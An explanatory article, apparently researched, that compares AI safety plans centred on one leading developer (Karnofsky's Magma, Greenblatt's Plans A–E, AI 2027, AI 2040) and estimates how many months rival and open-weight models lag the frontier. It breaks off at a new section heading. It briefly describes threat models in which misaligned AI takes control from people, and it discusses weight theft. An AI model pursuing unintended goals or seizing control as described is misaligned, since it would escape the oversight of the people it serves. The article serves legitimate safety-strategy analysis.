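# Rival developers, open-weight models and rival states in AI safety plans built around one leading developer

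## Safety plans built around one leading developer

An AI safety plan sets out what some actor should do as artificial intelligence nears the point where it could cause a catastrophe. Some plans address governments, but since 2022 many have addressed a single company, real or hypothetical, that builds the most capable AI in the world, takes the danger seriously and has to decide how fast to proceed. That company is the leader, and other developers and foreign states are its rivals. Rivals matter in these plans mostly because they limit how long the leader can be careful before somebody else builds equally capable AI with less care.

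The leader's lead over a rival is the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead is always relative to a particular rival, since a company can be a year ahead of one competitor and six weeks ahead of another. A fast follower is a rival that reaches the leader's earlier capabilities within months, partly by learning from the leader. Some rivals also publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. After such an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

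### Karnofsky's plan for Magma

The usual reference for such plans is a series of essays published in 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered what a careful company should do if it were about to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He called the company Magma, a name from an essay by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on how the training methods of the day could lead to an AI takeover.

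Karnofsky's method is nearcasting, which means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, he compares this to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up. He had several reasons for this approach. A scenario close to the present gives planners a starting point, and they can then ask how the real future is likely to differ. Thinking ahead is most valuable if transformative AI comes soon, because people will have little time to react. Planners who repeat the exercise every few years can also see how their advice changes and perhaps learn from that. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, and he acknowledged that his own implied a very abrupt jump from an ordinary world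 to an unrecognisable one, more abrupt than he really expected.

In the scenario, Magma's leadership has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within about a year by scaling up ordinary training, in which people reward the AI when they approve of what it has done, over a wide range of tasks. Magma then faces two opposing dangers. Action risk is the danger that training gives Magma's own AI goals nobody intended, and that the AI, if powerful enough, takes control away from people to pursue them. Inaction risk is the danger that Magma holds back and someone else deploys a dangerous system. Karnofsky thought the second outcome arguably worse, because a company willing to deploy when Magma will not may well be less careful.

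Without a lead, a careful company could do very little. Karnofsky supposes that Magma has more than six months but less than two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. This window covers only the time before anyone else is likely to deploy a system comparable to Magma's first transformative one. The whole story can last longer, since Magma keeps trying to stay ahead throughout. Using the window for safety work instead of building still stronger AI is called spending the lead.

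Karnofsky adds a hypothetical International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be a private nonprofit or a treaty body. It tracks projects that could produce transformative AI, presses developers to test properly and secure their systems, and can censure dangerous projects or get them shut down. In most of the discussion, its power comes from legitimacy, since it has attracted good people and governments usually follow its recommendations. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and IAIA both mean well and that each believes the other does, an optimistic setup he chose because it lets him consider more strategies.

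The plan has three phases, with admittedly fuzzy boundaries. In Phase 1, nobody yet has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. Magma works on alignment, guards its models against theft, seeks deals with other companies and publishes evidence about the danger. Phase 2 begins when Magma has such AI but less cautious actors could still deploy something dangerous. Magma uses its systems defensively, to find and patch security holes, watch for signs of misaligned AI elsewhere, compete with dangerous systems for money and influence, and help align its own next models. Phase 3 begins once the risk of a world run by misaligned AI is very low everywhere. The remaining risk is harm that people cause with AI that does as they ask, including attempts to seize power permanently.

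Karnofsky said he discussed only Magma and IAIA to keep things concrete and simple. He expected there to be other important actors, and thought readers could mostly work out what those actors should do from what he wrote about these two.

Karnofsky suggested that Magma could ease the race by making explicit deals with competing companies, including mergers, or by letting them hold shares in Magma so that they gain when it does well. He expected such deals to be easier once Magma looked like the probable winner, whereas in 2022, he thought, companies disagreed widely about which of them would matter. He also proposed that Magma and IAIA share more information with cautious developers than with incautious ones. If nothing milder would stop a dangerous deployment, IAIA could urge governments to suppress it, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. Karnofsky recognized that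 this might backfire, because a government that misread the warning might decide to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do.

### Six questions about rivals

Authors seldom state their assumptions about rivals, but readers can infer them by asking what the rivals would have to be like for each recommendation to be good advice. For example, delaying deployment by a year for safety testing is sound if the nearest competitor is eighteen months behind. If the competitor is four months behind and careless, the same delay leaves the deployment decision to that competitor. Six questions bring out most of the important assumptions.

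1. Is there one leader? A plan for Magma needs one developer far enough in front that its choices make a difference. With three developers level, a single company's restraint mainly changes who goes first.

2. How long is the lead, and over whom? Look for a number and then for the rival it refers to. Karnofsky's six to twenty-four months is a lead over everybody, which is a much stronger condition than a lead over the next American company.

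3. Are the others less careful? Inaction risk gets most of its force from the belief that they are. Yet Karnofsky offers two possible grounds for Magma's freedom to delay. Magma may have better funding, algorithms or staff, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. These are different worlds. In the former Magma has a real head start. In the latter the "lead" is largely other people's forbearance, and it disappears if they change their minds.

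4. Does their pace depend on the leader's? If rivals copy the leader, its releases speed them up and its pauses may slow them down. If they would have made the same progress anyway, the lead is simply a countdown.

5. Do capabilities stay contained? A lead measured in months can vanish in an afternoon if someone steals the weights, or if a follower publishes a model nearly as good. Karnofsky treats theft as a central threat, and tells Magma to begin on very strong security early.

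6. Do governments stay in the background? A company can plan around competitors that want customers. States can seize companies, cut off chips or sabotage data centres, and they can also enforce an agreement that no company could.

Karnofsky leans towards one developer with a substantial lead over its rivals, and governments that get involved only when asked. Later plans differ on these points.

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025) keeps the name Magma and asks what a responsible developer should do, as distinct from the world at large. Clymer advises Magma to scale up aggressively until AI meaningfully accelerates its own software research, and to put most of its safety effort before that point into preparation. He considers three outcomes for the company: it develops AI good enough to replace its human researchers, it joins a long coordinated pause, or it destroys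 itself as a competitor. His advice assumes that Magma must work to hold a lead, because it has to move quickly to have any influence and a coordinated pause requires rivals to agree to join.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks plans by how much political will they need and how much time for safety work it buys. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and yields about ten years, during which AI capability increases slowly and under control. Under Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company alone, which spends a lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment and then hands the remaining safety work over to AI, in what may be a rather makeshift state. In Plan D, even the company does not support the effort, and a small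 internal team with limited computing power concentrates on getting useful research out of the AI and preparing a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover rise from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, and he concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D.

Plan C is roughly Magma's situation with less time. Plans A and B are a different kind of plan, because the time comes from governments that restrain or outpace the rivals, so it matters much less whether one company is ahead.

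*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed picture of rivals. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one with a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and state that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out an existing company, and imagined the other developers three to nine months behind it.

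China's leading company, DeepCent, trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months in mid-2026. Export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, some of it from smuggled or older chips. The government then begins to nationalise AI research, merges the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent, and builds a vast data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies already pick up OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets and now prepare to steal its model weights. They may get only one chance, so they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. Meanwhile, several competing public models, one of them open-weight, match OpenBrain's earlier Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a stronger model.

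In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2027 scenario, published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its *AI 2040* announcement explains that the title refers to a scenario in which the governments in Washington and Beijing act decisively, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors would achieve this by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan does not rely on any one company leading.

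The table applies the six questions to these plans.

| | Karnofsky | Greenblatt | *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader? | Yes, Magma | In Plan C; under A and B governments provide the time | Yes, OpenBrain | No; the United States and China slow down together |
| How long a lead? | 6 to 24 months over everyone | A: about 10 years; B: 1 to 3 years; C: 2 to 9 months | 3 to 9 months over other companies; about 6 over DeepCent | Needs none; a deal buys about 10 years |
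| Others less careful? | Possibly, hence inaction risk; the nearest may be equally careful | Varies with political will | The leader is racing too | Neither state trusts the other, so both verify |
| Their pace depends on the leader's? | In part, through theft, leaks and hype | Does not distinguish the plans | Yes, through stolen secrets and perhaps stolen weights | Both sides share research |
| Capabilities contained? | Yes, given strong security | Does not distinguish the plans | No; theft threatens, and an open-weight model matches Agent-0 | Research is open; the two states watch the chips |
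| Governments in the background? | At first; they act if milder measures fail | In C and D, not in A and B | No; China nationalises its AI research | No, they are the main actors |

These assumptions are of different kinds. Karnofsky's lead is a stipulation, chosen so that some delay is possible in his scenario. The 2027 figures are forecasts, which events can refute. The cooperation in *AI 2040* is a goal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports a complaint from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an optimistic scenario makes it hard to tell goals from details included for realism, and many readers struggled with the same point. Readers need to know which kind each assumption is, because the right objection differs. Evidence that rivals are three months behind counts heavily against a forecast of nine months, but if the nine months were stipulated, it shows only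 that the advice applies to a different situation.

The leads in these sources also differ. Karnofsky gives Magma at least six months, while Greenblatt's Plan C ranges from two to nine months and the 2027 forecast from three to nine. A leader in the lower half of either range would fall short of Karnofsky's minimum. The front-runner's actual lead is an empirical question, but nobody should apply the Magma plan's advice about delay to a leader with only ten weeks.

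A lead can also grow or shrink because of what the leader has built. In the 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's own AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so overall progress runs at about 1.25 times the old speed. OpenBrain therefore gains about three months a year on a rival with equal computing power and no such help. If China stole the model, its research could speed up by nearly 50% too, and OpenBrain would lose this advantage. One critic of the scenario doubted that such a gap would open at all, arguing that the main American developers were close to one another and that researchers who change employers carry ideas with them even when their contracts forbid it.

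### Simplifying, and what it costs

Karnofsky's choice of two actors has a reasonable defence. Even if each of the six questions had only two answers, they would generate 64 different worlds, too many to plan for separately. A single worked case makes vague advice specific enough to be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this argument for *AI 2027*, whose predictions readers can check against events years later. A company also controls only its own conduct. If its plan depends on rivals behaving well first, its safety team has nothing to do in the meantime.

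This simplification tends to favour one party. When rivals are only a background threat, any developer can cite inaction risk as a reason to go ahead. Karnofsky knew this, and wanted a high bar for ever deploying a risky system on the ground that others would deploy a worse one, because each actor is naturally inclined to think the world better off if it goes first. In his story on Cold Takes, one character warns of disaster and another replies that the disaster he himself is trying to prevent is competing companies getting to market first. Every company in a race can say that, and may believe it. The argument is much harder to abuse if an author has to state who the rivals are, how careful they are and how quickly they would catch up.

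Another remedy is to start from the range of possible worlds. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that planners should cover the large early branches of the future before working out any one of them in depth, because those branches hold most of the probability. It takes as its model Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out four scenarios and what each would need in order to end well. In the one Barnett and Scher favour, "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They can then choose to stop frontier development everywhere until progress can safely resume, which might take decades. This scenario has no single leading developer like Magma. Such a broad plan is less detailed. It can show that a company-led strategy depends on many conditions,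 but not which tests the company should run in the months it has.

The AI Futures Project sets out a cooperative Plan A and, in Mowshowitz's summary, four alternatives: buy time by sabotaging China's efforts (B); use up the lead, roughly as in the 2027 scenario but with more awareness (C); race (D); or shut AI development down (S). These letters do not match Greenblatt's exactly. Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to Plan A was that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so a slowdown is unnecessary. The next criticisms he lists are that America would never agree and that China would never agree, both of which challenge the plan's assumptions about rivals. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this showed how hard the problem is. Plan A calls for a verified deal between the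 US and China, with openness about research and wide access to AI. Kokotajlo called it the least bad plan he knows of in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the 2027 scenario, responded soon after Karnofsky's essays appeared. He and a co-author kept Magma and asked what happens to its strategy when one assumption changes. Conditional on the nearcast, Lifland put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and his co-author put it at 56%. Lifland added that he might be significantly more pessimistic without the nearcast's guarantee of at least six months and a fairly cautious company.

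The most interesting change Lifland and his co-author made concerns the belief that the leader should deploy because it is the most careful. They argue that alignment is partly luck, for instance in which research agenda a company happens to trust. Suppose that the leader, Magma, has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and a less careful rival has a 4% chance. If Magma then runs a good test on its system, the result will usually lower its estimate, because in most cases the system is not well aligned, while a few very encouraging results keep the average at 10%. So in more than half of all cases Magma's estimate could fall below 4%, and it should then prefer that the rival deploy. Lifland and his co-author concluded that leading developers should agree in advance to deploy the most aligned AI together, whoever built it.

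They backed this up with a toy model. Each firm's alignment is a random number, uniform within 0.5 either side of a centre that depends on how much the firm invests in safety. The centre is 1 for the careful firm and 0.75 for its rival. The value of the future is the square of the deployed system's alignment, so it rises more than proportionally as alignment improves. The rival's system, untested, has an expected value of about 0.65. The careful firm tests its own system, which halves the range of possible alignment, and prefers the rival's system if the centre of the narrower range is below roughly 0.8. That happens about 30% of the time, but the figure depends on how the test is modelled. If the test only tells the careful firm whether its system falls in the upper or lower half of the original range, the firm prefers the rival's system half the time. In both versions the better-prepared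 developer often ends up with the worse system, which is enough to undermine a plan in which the leader's caution settles who should deploy.

The proposal depends on rivals being willing to reveal their systems' test results, to accept a verdict in favour of a competitor, and not to use the leader's hesitation to get ahead. Lifland and his co-author acknowledged that the plan might not be feasible if it made several careless developers much more likely to speed up.

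They closed with questions for others to take up, including how Magma's strategy would change if Magma were a government and how plausible the nearcast is, in particular how likely Magma is to have more than six months. They suggested that developers might cooperate, which would give Magma more than two years, or compete and spy on one another, which would leave it less than six months. On that view, the range in between, where Karnofsky put Magma, is the least likely. They offered this without evidence, as an argument someone might be able to make, but it depends on how much time Magma would have, which one can at least try to measure.

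## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

Plans state a lead in months, but tests of AI models produce scores. To convert scores into months, analysts take a follower's score, find the date when the leader's models first reached it, and count the time since. The resulting lag depends on which tests the analysts use, how close two scores must be to count as equal, and which dates they compare.

### From a score to a number of months

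The research institute Epoch AI makes this calculation with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is by finding the values that best fit all the results, so a model need not have taken every test. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning scores to two American models, 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

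The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, but the first American model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so it was about five months behind the frontier on release. Its lag then grew by a day every day, and would keep growing until somebody released a better open-weight model. Epoch therefore repeats the calculation for each day in a period and averages the results.

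Measuring the lead also requires a rule for when two scores count as equal. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models treats scores within one point of each other as the same. Its 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models uses a more generous rule. Epoch refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If that rule put Kimi K2.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), which held the top score until 5 February, the lag on release day would fall from 153 days to 74. Between January and May 2026, the generous rule gave an average lag of four months for open-weight models, compared with six months when a strictly higher score was required. The four-month figure is safer for a planner who would be in trouble if the lead turned out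 shorter than expected.

A rival's lag is the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. The lead that plans rely on is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and they can differ a good deal. If the rival is *g* points behind, the leader gains *b* points a year and the rival gains *c*, then the lag is *g/b* years and the lead is *g/c* years. They are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag about seven months. (The day-by-day count is lower because the frontier moves in jumps, and the count starts only at the jump that passed the rival.)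 A rival that gained just 10 points a year would need almost ten months to reach the leader's present score.

For older models, we know how long the lead lasted. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored less than a tenth of a point below it on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April. GPT-5's lead over these two companies therefore lasted about eight and a half months, but Kimi K2.6's lag at release was only five months. Both figures come from the same scores. They differ because the American frontier barely moved between August and mid-November, and the lag leaves out that plateau.

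The lead of the leader's newest model has to be forecast until a rival matches it. scaling01 attempted this in July 2026, after Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The best American model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. scaling01 estimated its score at 161 by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. scaling01 then extended the trend of the best Chinese models in a straight line and forecast that they would match that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. The separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave a lag of a little under nine months. The forecast assumes that these trends continue whatever American developers do, but they may not if the followers' progress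 depends on learning from the leader.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

On Epoch's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through December 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and was widest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are nearly the same measurement. In a late-2026 summary, 80,000 Hours put China's lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests.

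In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the American government, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks, which CAISI had chosen in advance, covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and two of them were not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

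A July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested how well two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then.

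AISI's overall estimate of the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or of long-range planning. It also warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber skills and finds that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

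Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag differently in September 2026, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla fitted a trend to these estimates and found that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. scaling01 puts the doubling time of this task length at about four months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best open-weight models manage tasks a little under half as long as the leading models do. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the 4.4-month figure is close to Epoch's.

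| Estimate | Rival | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | Capabilities index; within one point counts as equal | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Capabilities index; generous or strict matching | 4 or 6 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two not public | About 8 months |
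| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |

These figures differ less than the headlines about them do, but they show the gap changing in opposite directions. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months up to October 2025, so the gap on that measure widened slightly in 2026, while AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks.

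In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months if tighter American rules on chips and better defences against copying hold Chinese developers back. The article gives no method for that number, and it treats the six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index as a gap in intelligence generally. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis is better evidence that the gap is widening. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In Mozilla's data from the beginning of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader. New American models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which the Chinese models did somewhat worse, so the 18-point and three-point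 gaps are not directly comparable.

### Why 3% can mean half a year

A month earlier, the gap appeared to have almost vanished. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind, the smallest difference on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had estimated the gap at about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and which attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Inc. Russia also cites September scores on LiveBench, another composite test, where V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points, 2.8% below the best Anthropic model's 83.4. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had described the gap as "effectively closed" in the spring, with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March.

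To convert a percentage gap in scores into months, one must know how fast the leader's scores rise on the same test. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 3.9% behind the top model on Epoch's index and five months behind in time. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 100 from every score on the index would raise the 3.9% gap to nearly 11%, even though the models would be the same.

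Tests with a maximum score also understate the gap between two models when both score near the top. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the scale it reports, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 12.5 times as high. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 96% of the time, the same difference in ability produces a gap of less than four percentage points, because no model can score above 100%.

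DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on three mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. The gap was much wider on difficult hacking challenges (32% against 71%) and on a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language (44% against 78%). An average gap that includes many easy tests will therefore shrink as the leader approaches the top score on them, whether or not the follower is catching up. Bloomberg's measure of the gap fell from 15% to 3%, which could reflect real catching up, tests that leave the leader little room to improve, or both. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

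A near tie can also mean less in practice than it seems to. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in Stanford's comparison. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas in the summer of 2026 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich.

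### Release dates, tuned models and single scores

All these lags are times between public releases. Developers finish models before releasing them, and Epoch cautions that the leading closed developers do not always release their best ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, came out on 9 June, three and a half months after the staff got Mythos Preview.

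If both sides delay releasing their models, the internal lead equals the public lead plus the leader's delay minus the follower's delay. With a public lead of five months, a delay of three and a half months at the leader and one month at the follower, the internal lead is seven and a half months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. scaling01 guesses that American companies' longer safety testing hides about a month of their lead. The leader knows its own delay but not its rivals'. If it compares its unreleased model with their released ones, it will overestimate its lead by the length of their delay.

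Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it looked comparable to models that were eight months old. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, so it thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too small. Measurements can also overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

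The hardest problem for a planner is that one score stands for many skills. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, NDTV reported. scaling01 estimated that it was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested it on 41 security flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 finished far behind them without reaching the hardest stages, according to The Decoder.

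A developer worried about AI-assisted hacking should therefore look at the lag on cyber tasks, and one worried about rivals automating AI research needs the lag on research tasks, which none of these general indexes measures separately. Cost also matters, because a rival that is months behind in ability may still be able to afford many more attempts. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

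### Which lead a plan can use

American developers overtake one another too quickly for any of them to be the leader in Karnofsky's sense. On Epoch's index, Google took the top score with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a point of each other. Google took the lead on 19 February, and OpenAI regained it two weeks later. Epoch's 90% intervals for these scores are around ten points wide, so on most of those days nobody could say with confidence which developer was ahead.

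The lead that matters for a plan is the one over the nearest rival that will not cooperate. On 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, that model led those scored on Epoch's index with 159.4. Google's best was at 156.6 and Anthropic's at 156.2, levels that OpenAI had passed on 5 March. If OpenAI had slowed down alone that day, it would therefore have had a lead of about seven weeks by the backward count. That count is generous because it leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April and had no Epoch score. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for that model is right, OpenAI was already behind Anthropic and had no lead.

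If Google and Anthropic had joined OpenAI, the next American rival would have been Meta, at 155.1, a level OpenAI had reached eleven weeks earlier. If Meta had joined too, the nearest rival on these figures would have been Moonshot, five months behind. That is still less than the six months Karnofsky assumed as a minimum, although the forward count he needed could be longer, as it was for GPT-5. OpenAI on its own would not have had the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for a plan that relies on a single company.

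The 2026 debate about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, divides cooperators from rivals along national lines. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites the argument of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly China, because projects there would otherwise pull ahead. On the estimates above, that lead is between four and nine months. American companies can use that time only if they slow down together. Until they do, each can usually count on a few weeks at most.

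## Estimating how much rivals' progress depends on the leader

The gap of four to nine months between American and Chinese models opened while both sides worked as fast as they could and Chinese developers could learn from American ones. Anyone proposing that the leader slow down needs to know how large the gap would then be. To estimate this, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits Chinese capability into two components. One is homegrown and comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, copied outputs, purchased training material, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as research assistants.

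Borrowed progress is the part of a follower's capability that comes from the leader's work. If planners treat followers' speed as fixed, they will misjudge what the leader loses by being cautious, and the more borrowed progress there is, the larger their error will be.

### How followers learn from a leader

The most discussed route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and, where visible, the reasoning behind them.

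Distillation saves so much because of how the leading companies now train their models. According to Hindustan Times, American firms spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of solving a problem, and training strengthens the ones that work. A follower that distils gets the successful attempts without spending computing power on the failures. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that gains also spread from one Chinese developer to others.

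Followers also learn which methods work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways this happens: researchers gossip, move to companies with less computing power, or reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

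The computing power needed to match an already achieved capability also falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall per year using one way of averaging the data and a 16-fold fall using the median. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers probably used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

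Training material gets cheaper too. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reports that vendors often sell the same material more widely, and for far less, some months later. If one of two otherwise identical laboratories waited and bought its environments for a tenth of the price, it would get the same training results and have money left over.

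Rivals can learn methods from the leader's published papers and blog posts, and a successful product shows them which direction to pursue. According to a source cited by AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Theft can give a rival everything at once. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) judge that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. ChinaTalk calls all these routes drafting, after the way cyclists ride behind one another to escape the wind.

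Chinese developers depend on American chips, which Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. But the chips would work just as well if the leader paused, so for judging the effect of a slowdown, they belong with the follower's own resources. Borrowed progress is the progress that would stop if the leader stopped producing things to learn from.

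### The Institute for Progress estimate

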